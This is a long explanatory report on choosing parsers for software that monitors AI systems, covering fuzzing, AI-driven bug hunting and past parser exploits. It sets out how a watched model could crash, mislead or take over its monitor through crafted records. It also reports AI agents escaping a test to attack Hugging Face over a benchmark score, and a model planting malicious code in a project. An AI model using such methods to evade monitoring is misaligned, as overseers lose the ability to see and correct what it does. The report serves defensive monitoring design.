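# Custom or Widely Tested Parsing Code for Monitors of AI Systems

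## What is the choice, and why does a monitor's parser matter?

A monitor of an AI system is software that reads records of the system's activity and raises an alarm when the activity looks wrong. Some monitors apply fixed rules, while others use a second AI model to read and score the records. Both kinds need a parser, which is ordinary code that first turns the incoming bytes into structured data, such as a command, its output and the time it ran. Whoever builds the monitor has to write a parser or use an existing one.

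The builder can use a public parsing library that thousands of projects rely on and that testers have fed bad input for years, or write a private parser for this one monitor and keep it secret. The monitored AI system (the watched model) has probably read the public library's source code in training, so it may know where the weak spots are. It has never seen the private parser, but hardly anyone else has either, and mistakes survive in code that few people have tested.

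The choice of parser is more than a minor engineering question because builders can't rely on the watched model to behave. In August 2026 Semafor reported on OpenAI agents that escaped a test and reached the open internet. Roughly 700 of them took part in attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as part of an effort to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. This doesn't show that such agents would attack a monitor, but anyone who plans for agents that attack another company over a test score should probably also plan for agents that attack the software watching them. Software has to do the first reading because of the volume of material. In this incident, outside investigators found about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), plus more than 70,000 messages and files.

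### The path of one record

AI companies already run monitors of this kind. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that checks finished sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents. It examines the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. Designs differ, but a record might pass through such a system as follows.

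Suppose the watched model is a coding agent and runs a command that lists the files in a folder. The program that operates the agent, usually called a harness, notes the command, the output and the time. It packs them into one record, perhaps in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a key, and puts the record's length at the front. The record joins the telemetry, the stream of logs, messages and files that leaves the watched model's side. In a strict design, the telemetry then crosses a one-way link, which carries data to the monitor and lets nothing travel back. A small program on the monitor's side receives the bytes and passes them to the parser. The parser works out where the record begins and ends, finds the keys, and fills in a data structure in the monitor's memory. The monitor's rules or AI model can examine the record only after this step, and a person sees it only after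 they have.

The harness wrote the keys and the length, but the command is the watched model's text verbatim. Much of the output may be the model's text too, since it could have created the files whose names appear there. The model can choose very long names, odd characters, or text that looks like the start of a new record. If it has broken into the harness, it can also choose the keys and lengths. The builder can't discard hostile content before parsing, because the monitor exists to find that content and must parse it to do so.

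Parsers have a poor reputation among security people for this reason. In *Parsers*, a talk from the US defence research agency DARPA, Wallach (2025) placed them at the outer edge of every program's attack surface, meaning the parts that an attacker can reach. The talk also said that hand-written parsers in C and C++ "allegedly" account for 80 percent of the entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The exact figure doesn't matter much here, because a monitor's parser is the first code on the trusted side to handle data that a possible attacker wrote.

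### One bad number, three harms

Suppose each text field in a format starts with its own length. One field has a stated length of 500 bytes, but only the five bytes of the word "hello" follow. A careful parser compares the stated length with what arrived, rejects the record and reports it. A parser that skips this check takes 500 bytes anyway, and the result depends on what comes after the five bytes and on how the programmer wrote the copying step.

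If a parser reads past the end of a record and no more data follows, it will probably **crash**. A C program reads on into memory it doesn't own, and the operating system shuts it down. In memory-safe languages (roughly, everything except C and C++, in Wallach's phrase), reading past the end of an array fails in a predictable way. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still stops if nobody wrote code to handle the failure. While it is down, the model it watches acts unobserved. If the monitor restarts and reads the same record, it stops again.

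If more records follow the five bytes, the parser takes the next 495 bytes of them as the rest of the field, and the result is a **misreading**. If one of those records showed the agent deleting a log, the deletion becomes text inside a greeting, and no rule about deletions will match it. With a well-chosen number, the false field ends exactly where a later record starts, so the parser carries on normally. A memory-safe language does not prevent this, because no memory error has occurred. Many other parsing problems can cause the same harm. Wallach noted, for example, that JSON does not define what should happen when the same key appears twice in one object. If a record contains "command" twice, with a harmless value and a harmful one, one program may keep the first and another the last, and the monitor may read the command that never ran.

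A **takeover** requires one more mistake. Suppose the programmer set aside 64 bytes for the field, since no legitimate record needs more, and the parser copies 500 bytes into that space. The extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which in C can include the address where the processor continues when the copying routine ends. Those bytes came from records that the monitored model wrote, so the model may be able to choose that address and make the monitor run the model's instructions. Compilers and operating systems have protections that make this harder.

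Memory-safety bugs are flaws that let input read or overwrite memory it should not reach, and length fields are a classic source of them. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read sensitive memory because the code accepted a length field without checking it. Wallach also described work on Open5GS, an open-source core for 5G phone networks, in which researchers found 37 bugs in the handling of two protocols. The consequences ranged from a crashed server to an attacker running code on it. The root cause was that the code did not check whether part of a message was valid. For example, it might copy a field without first checking its length.

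For most software, a takeover is plainly the worst of these outcomes, but the order is less clear for a monitor. If a monitor crashes, someone can at least notice that it has stopped reporting. If it misreads its input, it keeps running normally with the facts wrong, which may be all a misbehaving model needs. Research on monitoring tends to set this problem aside. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), for instance, assumes that attackers can influence an agent's actions but cannot delete or modify the recorded events. That is a fair assumption for a study of how well an auditor judges what it reads, but it doesn't rule out parser flaws, which can make a monitor work from the wrong data even when every stored byte is unchanged.

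### What a one-way link stops

Engineers build one-way links from hardware, often called data diodes. The *unidirectional gateway* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes hardware that is "physically unable to send any information at all back to the source network". This is useful for an AI monitor because the watched model gets no error messages and no sign of whether an attack worked. If the model takes control of the monitor, the monitor still can't send anything back to it over the link.

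The same bytes still arrive, however. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with the FBI and other partner agencies, warns that a diode "solely ensures data directionality". It describes almost exactly the arrangement above, a diode that takes in untrusted content with software parsers behind it, and does not consider this a full solution because the parsers may have vulnerabilities. The agencies were writing about factories and power plants, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists a central audit or monitoring system among the typical uses of such connections, and it also treats a diode alone as insufficient.

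A compromised AI monitor behind a diode can still send data out if it also has an ordinary update channel. Ormandy (2015), of Google's Project Zero, described how he and a colleague took over a FireEye security appliance that only watched a copy of a network's traffic. An attacker only had to send an email across that network, and the recipient didn't have to open it. The appliance unpacked the attachment to inspect it, and one of its inspection tools could be made to run code from the file. Such appliances typically had a second connection, to the internet, for updates and management, so an attacker who took one over could send data out even though the network tap was passive. FireEye fixed the flaw within two days.

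### The Witty worm

The best-known attack on a monitor through its parser is older. It targeted RealSecure and BlackICE, products from the American company Internet Security Systems (ISS) that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. CERT Coordination Center's *Internet Security Systems Protocol Analysis Module (PAM) does not properly handle ICQ* (2004) records that ISS had its products parse messaging protocols to detect attacks on messaging software. The products contained a parser for ICQ, a popular instant messaging service, only because they were monitors.

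That parser copied a user's nickname, names and email address into a 512-byte space without checking that they fitted. Maiffret (2004), in *Internet Security Systems PAM ICQ Server Response Processing Vulnerability*, the advisory from the security firm eEye, explained that an attacker could gain full control of the machine by sending one packet with a forged return address, without needing a reply. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, added that the parser processed any packet with the right source port, whether or not any program on the machine was listening for it.

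eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, ISS released a corrected version the next day, and eEye published its advisory on 18 March. On the evening of 19 March, Pacific time, someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It became known as Witty, after a phrase in its code. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, which they put down to a prepared list of targets or to machines the attacker already controlled. Most of the vulnerable machines had the worm within about 45 minutes. Early reports spoke of up to 50,000 infections, according to Computerworld, but ISS estimated about 12,000, and Shannon and Moore gave the same number as an upper limit. Witty then overwrote random parts of each machine's disk until the machine failed. Twelve hours after the start, half the infected machines had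 gone quiet, mainly, Shannon and Moore believed, because the worm had crashed them.

The product was proprietary and had a modest user base. Witty's pool of victims was roughly a tenth the size of the next smallest widespread worm's, and Shannon and Moore remarked that users of less common software had until then thought themselves relatively safe. But the case is limited evidence about private parsers, because anyone could buy the product and experiment with it, even though its source code was closed. Weaver and Ellis thought the worm's author had probably tested it before release, which would have required only a couple of machines. The author may also have had eEye's description of the flaw to work from. The worm relied on fixed locations in memory, so it could infect only one exact version of the parser; on older versions it might have caused only a crash. An attacker has none of this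 help against a parser for as long as it stays on one company's servers.

### The two options

A vetted parser is a public, widely used parser that people have reviewed and fuzzed for years (fuzzing a program means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and recording the failures). A bespoke parser is written for a single monitor and kept private.

The case for a vetted parser is that new parsers have bugs, which emerge mostly through testing and time. Wallach used to give students at Rice University two weeks to write a JSON parser. Some wrote code that looked too far ahead in the input and got wrong answers, and sophisticated automated tests helped them fix their bugs. A vetted library has had years of testing, on a scale that a monitoring team is unlikely to match. Once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can exploit it, even one that has memorised the code. Secrecy is much more fragile,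 because a single leaked file can leave the builder of a custom parser with public code that nobody has vetted.

The argument for a custom parser is that widely tested code still has flaws, and the watched model can look for them if the code is public. If it can also get a copy to run, it can test an attack until it works and then send it once. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) tells organisations in high-risk settings to assume they face attackers who can develop or obtain attacks on zero-days, flaws that the defenders don't yet know about. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* adds that AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses is one of the agency's reasons for the new advice. If the parser is custom and sits behind a one-way link, the model can't study the code or test attacks on it. It has to guess at a flaw and send its guess to the system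 that is looking for misconduct. A custom parser can also be short, since it has only one format to read, and the NCSC's guidance for industrial systems favours simple data formats because they give an attacker less to exploit.

Both arguments rely on three properties that often occur together but don't have to. Wide use means that many people run the code, which brings bug reports but also makes the code a more valuable target for attackers. Wide testing means that people have looked for flaws, and it is the property that removes them. Public readability means that anyone can study the source, and it is how the code gets into a model's training data.

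Real software combines these properties in different ways. The Apache Commons string library is public and popular, but it failed what Wallach called a simple fuzz test. The flawed tool inside FireEye's appliance was also open source, but when Ormandy read the code, it wasn't obvious to him that it was safe to use on untrusted files. ISS's parser was closed source and had thousands of users, and it still contained an unchecked copy of the most basic kind. A custom parser is by definition little used and unread by outsiders, but its builder can still test it.

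A literature search found no published experiment that compares the two choices for an AI monitor by having a model attack both a widely tested parser and a custom one. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from phone networks, security appliances and common libraries, where the attackers were mostly people and could usually get a copy of the target or see whether an attack had worked.

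## How many flaws remain in widely tested parsers?

Nobody knows exactly how many flaws remain in any given library, but most libraries probably still have some. During 2026, AI systems that read source code found hundreds of old flaws in software that people had tested for years. Many were in very large programs such as browsers, and a small, thoroughly tested parser probably has far fewer. So a builder needs to know how much of a particular library's code the testing reached. For popular parsers written in C or C++, much of that testing is fuzzing.

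### How fuzzing works

A tester first writes a harness, a short program that passes a block of bytes to the function under test. For a monitor, that would be the function that reads one record. The tester also supplies seeds, sample inputs that are usually valid. The fuzzer then mutates a seed by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes or joining it to another seed, and runs the harness on the result. It can do this hundreds or thousands of times a second.

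Most random changes to an input make a parser reject it at the first check, so modern fuzzers also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains the usual method. The fuzzer records each "edge", a move from one block of code to another, and keeps any input that reaches a new edge to mutate it further.

Suppose a record format uses one byte for lengths below 128 and two bytes for longer ones. The seed contains the word "hello", with a length of 5. If the fuzzer flips the top bit of the length byte, 5 becomes 133, and the parser runs its code for long fields for the first time. The fuzzer saves this input and mutates it further. Eventually, one of the resulting inputs has a length field that exceeds the amount of data after it.

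If the parser doesn't check bounds, it reads too far, but reading a few extra bytes often causes no visible failure. Testers therefore build the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which checks every memory access and stops the program at the first bad one. The fuzzer saves the input that caused the stop so a developer can replay it.

Google has run a free service of this kind, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A project's developers supply the harnesses and build instructions. Google's machines regularly rebuild the project, fuzz it in short sessions (around ten minutes a day by default) and file a report for each failure. Reports stay private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page lists more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs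 found and fixed across 1,000 projects as of May 2025, the latest total available there.

Those totals are good evidence that fuzzing removes flaws. Shirai and colleagues examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects and found that a substantial number of the bugs existed before fuzzing began and were found early. A vetted parser has already been through this first round of finding and fixing bugs, but a new private parser hasn't unless its builder arranges one.

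### Why flaws survive years of fuzzing

GStreamer is the software that Ubuntu's desktop uses to open audio and video files. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had missed them because GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19 percent of its code, according to public statistics. OSS-Fuzz tested some other projects much more extensively. The compression library bzip2 had 93 percent coverage, and OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers.

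Poppler, Ubuntu's standard PDF library, looked much better tested, with 16 fuzzers and about 60 percent code coverage. But it relies on other libraries for fonts and images, and GitHub's researcher concluded from their low coverage that the fuzzer got no feedback from them. The document viewer built on Poppler also loaded DjVuLibre, a library for an old rival of PDF, and the fuzzing build didn't include that library. DjVuLibre had a critical flaw that let an attacker take over the computer of anyone who opened a malicious document. Few people still use the format, but the library was installed by default on millions of machines. The same risk applies to a monitor, since a JSON library or log reader may load other code to handle compression or unusual text encodings.

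Sometimes fuzzing stops without anyone noticing. About 9.4 percent of OSS-Fuzz projects experience build failures, according to earlier research summarised in *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats a project with almost no reported bugs over a long period as probably badly set up rather than free of bugs.

Even complete coverage is no guarantee. GitHub's post gives the example of a small web server that calculates a size like this:

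size = content length ÷ (2 × 2,156 − padding)

The client chooses the padding, and if it chooses 4,312, the server divides by zero and stops. The fuzzer had run this function 1,910 times without finding the problem. It covered the line on its first run, and after that nothing guided it toward one padding value over another. If it had drawn 32-bit numbers purely at random, 1,910 attempts would have had less than one chance in two million of hitting 4,312. Real fuzzers choose values less randomly, but they face the same difficulty. Some fuzzers can track the values that go into a division, and the post's author built a tool that treats different ranges of a variable as separate paths. This creates many extra paths, so testers have to pick the variables that matter. A person reading the code could find the flaw in a minute by checking whether the divisor can be zero.

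Fuzzers also have difficulty finding flaws that take a lot of data or time to trigger. One flaw in libxml2, a popular XML parser, is triggered only by inputs larger than 2 gigabytes, while the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about 1 megabyte by default. A monitor's builder can guard against many of these flaws by rejecting oversized records before they reach the parser, provided that each rejection raises an alarm.

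Gaps in testing have also left flaws in JSON parsers. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports a new vulnerability in cJSON, a small JSON library written in C. A person had already written a harness for the function that contained it, but a second, AI-generated harness exercised the function differently and found the flaw. Another AI-generated harness exposed a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades, and Google thought the existing harnesses could not have found it.

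In 2023, attackers found one such flaw before defenders did. It was in libwebp, Google's library for reading WebP images, which Chrome, Firefox and many other programs use. OSS-Fuzz had tested libwebp for years when Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported the flaw, which attackers were already using. The decoder builds lookup tables from numbers in the image file. Its programmers had reserved enough memory for the largest tables that valid numbers could require, but the code started filling a table before confirming that the numbers were valid, so invalid numbers could make it write past the end of that memory. To trigger this, a file needed several valid tables of the greatest possible size followed by a malformed one, which random mutation is very unlikely to produce. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company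 XBOW used AI agents in August 2026 to build a three-part attack on Chrome. One part used a different bug, in a decoder for animated WebP images.

All of these flaws make a program crash or misuse memory, which fuzzers are designed to detect. Fuzzers usually miss misreadings. If an input has two "command" fields and the parser keeps only the harmless one, the parser finishes normally and the fuzzer reports nothing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says more generally that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Testers can add a check for misreadings, for example by giving the same input to two parsers and comparing the results, but ordinary fuzzing doesn't include such a check, even if it runs for years.

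### What AI review has found since

AI systems now look for flaws as a person would, by reading the code and working out what could go wrong. The best direct comparison with fuzzing is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's Project Zero. It compares two tools that look for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an AI system that reviews new code and writes test cases to prove its findings.

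From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to at least one fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. These counts depend heavily on filtering. BigSleep filed more reports of all kinds (441 to 316), but Fuzzilli filed more that were labelled as vulnerabilities (178 to 95). Many of the reports labelled as vulnerabilities were duplicates or needed no action.

The overlap between the two tools' findings matters more here than the near tie. In the bug tracker, 25 percent of the vulnerabilities overlapped. Groß thought this method would miss some matches, so Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Those put the overlap at roughly 60 percent. On either figure, each tool found many flaws that the other did not.

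The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both tools missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method gives an estimated total of 45 × 37 ÷ *m* flaws, where *m* is the number that both tools found. If 25 percent of the distinct flaws were common to both, *m* is about 16, the total is about 100, and about 35 flaws remain unfound. If the figure is 60 percent, *m* is about 31, the total is about 54, and about three remain. Groß did not make this calculation, and the 60 percent comes from a different set of flaws, so the results are only illustrative. They are probably also too low, because the method assumes that flaws that are hard to find with one tool are no harder than usual to find with the other. Both tools also concentrate on newly added code, so the comparison gives little information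 about flaws that have been in V8 for years.

Firefox provides better evidence of old flaws. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox's developers fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. One was 20 years old and was in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. Fuzzers had missed another for years because triggering it required a table with more than 65,535 added rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number. Like the web server's division by zero, this bug was in code that was easy to reach, but only an unusual value triggered it.

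AI reviewers used to produce many false alarms, and experience still varies. A Mozilla engineer said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) that the team had seen fewer than 15 false alarms in total, largely because the system had to prove each bug by triggering it. But on 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of code flaws under the reward programme for its open-source projects because the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid, according to Root.cz's *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*. The Firefox figures count bugs that developers fixed, so false alarms can't explain them.

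PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites, had an even more serious case in October 2026. Researchers, working partly with an OpenAI model, found two flaws that would let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that both flaws had existed for decades and that some sites, including certain Wikipedia services, went offline until they could install the fix. Exploiting the flaws took a very complex chain of steps, which may partly explain why nobody had reported them earlier.

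The largest count comes from NOVA, a system built by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* reports that NOVA read 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 85 of which were already on record. Just 8 percent were of the kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. The total warrants caution because Unit 42 confirmed the findings with its own system and has named none of the affected projects, and because a few large applications produced a big share of the findings. Many were also access-control mistakes, where a program lets users do things they have no permission to do. A parser that only turns bytes into fields makes no decisions about permission. Still, the 8 percent figure suggests that fuzzing alone leaves whole classes of flaw almost entirely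 undetected.

This evidence doesn't show how many flaws a small parser has. Firefox has millions of lines of code and V8 contains several compilers, while cJSON's main source file has only a few thousand lines. Some of the Firefox flaws also required interactions between distant parts of the browser, and a parser that reads one record and returns has no such interactions.

### A project where AI review found little

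curl, which transfers data over networks, is closer in size to what a monitor might use, though at about 176,000 lines of C it is still far larger than a JSON parser. Its developers have fuzzed it for years and paid for several outside audits. In May 2026 they received a scan of the code by Mythos, the model that had found so much in Firefox. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes the result. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had expected a long list, but the report named five vulnerabilities, and the team accepted only one, of low severity. The scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It also found no problems in the most heavily tested areas, which include the core of the URL parser.

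This is probably the best evidence for using a vetted parser, since Mythos found no flaws in the code most like a monitor's parser. But other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code that had just been thoroughly reviewed.

Curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, and SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* reports that one dated from March 2001. That flaw, a logic error that causes no crash, let curl reuse a connection after the user's certificate settings had changed. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code, and that by the next day Stenberg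 had counted 29 reports from it. Six became published vulnerabilities. Fort is AISLE's chief scientist and has an obvious interest in the story, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) also credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else has found in curl.

The October release fixed 24 more. One was a memory flaw in uploads over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol. Its finder showed that a malicious server could use it to run code on the user's machine. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* adds that the flaw affected only versions from 8.12.0 onwards, so it was fairly new. To take over a machine, an attacker had to know exactly how the program was built and how its memory was laid out, and the developers expected most real attempts to end in a crash. In November another AI scan, by a service from Anthropic,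 reported 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

### Are the flaws running out?

The Firefox developers think all the remaining flaws can be found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have benefited from flaws that machines couldn't find and that took an expert months of work. If machines can find all of them cheaply, defenders can find them too, and attackers lose that advantage. Some of curl's experience fits this view. Stenberg wrote in May that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, and the November scan produced nothing serious.

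But when a tool finds no flaws, that mostly shows the limits of the tool. Two leading AI tools had nothing left to report in curl in August, and developers have fixed at least two dozen more vulnerabilities since. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, seems to have even more flaws left to find. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI scan in October that produced 2,300 candidate bugs and reproduced 1,700 of them. The scan turned 948 into working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $1,300 each. In the ten days it took, other people fixed more than 100 other flaws of this type. The kernel is far larger than a parser, but a monitor normally runs on a kernel, so even a monitor with a perfect parser would be exposed to an attacker who had gained limited access to the machine some other way.

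Code changes also introduce new flaws. In one study that Shirai and colleagues cite, recent changes had introduced about 77 percent of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. Repairs can cause problems too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two AI models from the first half of 2026 to fix six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom blocked every way of reaching the flaw without also changing how the program behaved. A parser for a stable format has an advantage because its developers can leave most of the code unchanged.

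So simple memory errors in small, well-covered parsing code are probably becoming scarce. This conclusion doesn't extend to logic errors, or to flaws in rarely used features or recently added code.

The small share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit is a poor guide to the risk for a monitor. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives Google's estimate that attackers exploited 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Criminals choose among thousands of flaws and millions of victims, and they ignore most of both. A monitored model that tried to disable its monitor would have only one target, and a flaw that criminals would ignore could be enough.

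A company can also ask its newest model to search the library for flaws before monitoring that model. This is worth doing, but a model that intended to attack the monitor would have a reason to hide the most useful flaws it found. It would be safer to have other models and ordinary fuzzers search the same code too.

### Risks that come with popularity

Popular libraries tend to gain features because different users want different things. Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, had a feature that looked up values while writing a message. If the logged text contained a certain pattern with a server's address, Log4j contacted that server and could download and run code from it. This flaw, named Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. It let attackers take over a vulnerable server by getting it to log text they had written, for instance by entering it as a username.

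An ordinary crash detector would not have caught Log4Shell, because Java is a memory-safe language and the library was working as its programmers had designed it. Google's list of OSS-Fuzz announcements includes one about improving its tools to catch Log4Shell, dated about a week after the disclosure. The case closely resembles that of an AI monitor, whose job is to record text that the watched model wrote. A strict one-way link with no other connection would have stopped the download, but a monitor with ordinary internet access for updates might have fetched the code. A custom parser that reads one format would be unlikely to include a feature that fetches code.

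Popularity also gives people a reason to plant flaws. xz is a compression library that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that, on some systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Part of the malicious code was in files disguised as test data for the decompressor. The same account had earlier persuaded OSS-Fuzz to build xz without a mechanism that the backdoor later relied on. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few stable versions.

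AI systems may also try to plant malicious code in public projects. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model under test had submitted malicious code to a real one. A monitored model with internet access could in principle help write the library that its monitor uses to read the model's records. Because the xz code was public, an outsider could investigate it and explain what had happened. Fewer people would have been in a position to notice a problem in a private parser, but an attacker would first have needed access to the company's own code.

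Fixing a flaw in a public library creates a further risk, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Help Net Security describes one case in which attackers exploited a flaw within four days of its disclosure, whereas Unit 42 puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days. Until a monitor is updated, it runs code with a publicly known flaw.

### What to check before calling a library vetted

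A monitor may call only a handful of a library's functions, and their coverage may be higher or lower than the library's total. A builder can look up those functions in the coverage reports that OSS-Fuzz publishes. GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90 percent coverage before trying anything more advanced. That is a sensible minimum, but even 100 percent coverage would have missed the web server's flaw, so a builder should also read the code for lengths, divisors and counters that the watched model can set. Google found that different options can expose different bugs, so the harness should call the functions with the same settings as the monitor.

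The builder should then list every other library the parser loads and check that each one is part of the fuzzing build and gets real coverage. The builder should also confirm that the fuzzing build has succeeded recently. Removing an optional dependency is usually better than testing it. If the monitor never receives compressed records, it doesn't need a decompressor. It's also usually better to remove library features that act on the text they read, such as Log4j's lookups, than to test them.

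Finally, the flaws that testing finds still need someone to fix them, and a popular project won't always have enough people to do it. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, noted that the current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop working on it in April 2027, and doubted that a new team would appear. curl itself stopped taking vulnerability reports for a time in July 2026 to relieve its security team, according to AISLE (2026). A builder can check how quickly a project has released fixes over the past year and how many people made them. The monitor's own team also has to install fixes promptly. A monitor behind a one-way link needs a separate route for updates, and if using that route takes weeks of approvals, the monitor will run code with a published flaw during those weeks.

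## How many more flaws does new or obscure code carry?

A new line of code is probably several times more likely to contain a vulnerability than a line that people have used and repaired for five years. That estimate comes from large projects with many reviewers, so the gap may be wider for a private parser that only one team has looked at. But a private parser can be much shorter than a library, and the number of flaws an attacker can reach depends on the code's length as well as its quality.

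### How flaws decay with age

When programmers add code to a project, they add some flaws with it, and people find and fix those flaws over the following years. Suppose that in any given month, people have the same chance of finding each flaw that is still there. The number of flaws then falls exponentially, like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

share of flaws remaining after *t* years = e^(−*t* ÷ *L*)

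Here *L* is the average lifetime of a flaw, measured from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. If *L* is four years, about 29 percent of the flaws remain after five years.

Google used this model in 2024 to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The two ends of the range use different values of *L*. The low end uses vulnerability lifetimes measured in open-source software by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) for *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Those lifetimes averaged 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years, and e^(5 ÷ 4.1) is 3.4. The high end uses the shorter lifetimes Google had seen in Android and in Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. An average of 2.5 years, the figure in Google's simulation, gives e^(5 ÷ 2.5), or 7.4.

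Android's history is a partial test of the model. Around 2019 its developers began to write new code mostly in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ alone. By 2024 memory-safety bugs had fallen from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. Their number had fallen too, although most of the code was still in the old languages. The model predicts this, because the old code was aging and developers were adding few new flaws. Google noted that its other efforts to make the old code safer may have helped.

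Estimating flaws per line from lifetimes also requires assuming that programmers made about as many mistakes per line five years ago as they do now. This assumption has some support from *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, in which Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system, and nine years in Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

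These lifetimes are estimates. Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 published vulnerabilities from 11 popular projects, each written mainly in C or C++. They estimated each flaw's lifetime from when programmers had last edited the lines around its fix. The estimate for a single flaw was often off by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out. For 1,171 flaws whose history was already known, the average estimate was 117 days too long.

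The average lifetime of a flaw ranged from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 in tcpdump, a program that reads network traffic and prints it in readable form. Tcpdump and the similar program Wireshark are the closest things in the study to a monitor's parser, and flaws lasted longer than average in both. Using Wireshark's average of five years, the formula predicts that five-year-old code is only 2.7 times cleaner than new code. Using tcpdump's average, it predicts 1.8 times. The tcpdump figure is rough because it rests on about a hundred flaws whose lifetimes don't follow the exponential curve well. Still, parsing code may need more than five years to reach the quality that Google's range suggests.

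A more basic problem is that Alexopoulos and colleagues could count only flaws that someone had found and fixed. If people mostly search new code, old code will look cleaner than it is. The researchers considered this and doubted that people search old code much differently from even older code. In the four projects they checked, flawed lines were also younger on average than the code as a whole. But they finished several years before AI systems began finding decades-old flaws in popular software. Some of the apparent decay probably came from flaws that the tools of the time couldn't find.

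For someone choosing a library, the age of the lines of code matters rather than the age of the library, because an old library can contain a new number parser. Code improves over time only because people find and fix its flaws, so a private parser that reads only well-formed records for five years may be about as flawed at the end as it was at the start.

### Samsung's Qmage codec

Qmage is an image format from Quramsoft, a supplier that has worked with Samsung since about 2005. Samsung used it for icons and graphics in its own apps. From late 2014, all Samsung phones included code to read Qmage files in Skia, the graphics library that Android uses to display nearly everything. Samsung apparently meant the format only for its own files, but any app that displayed pictures would also decode a Qmage file from a stranger.

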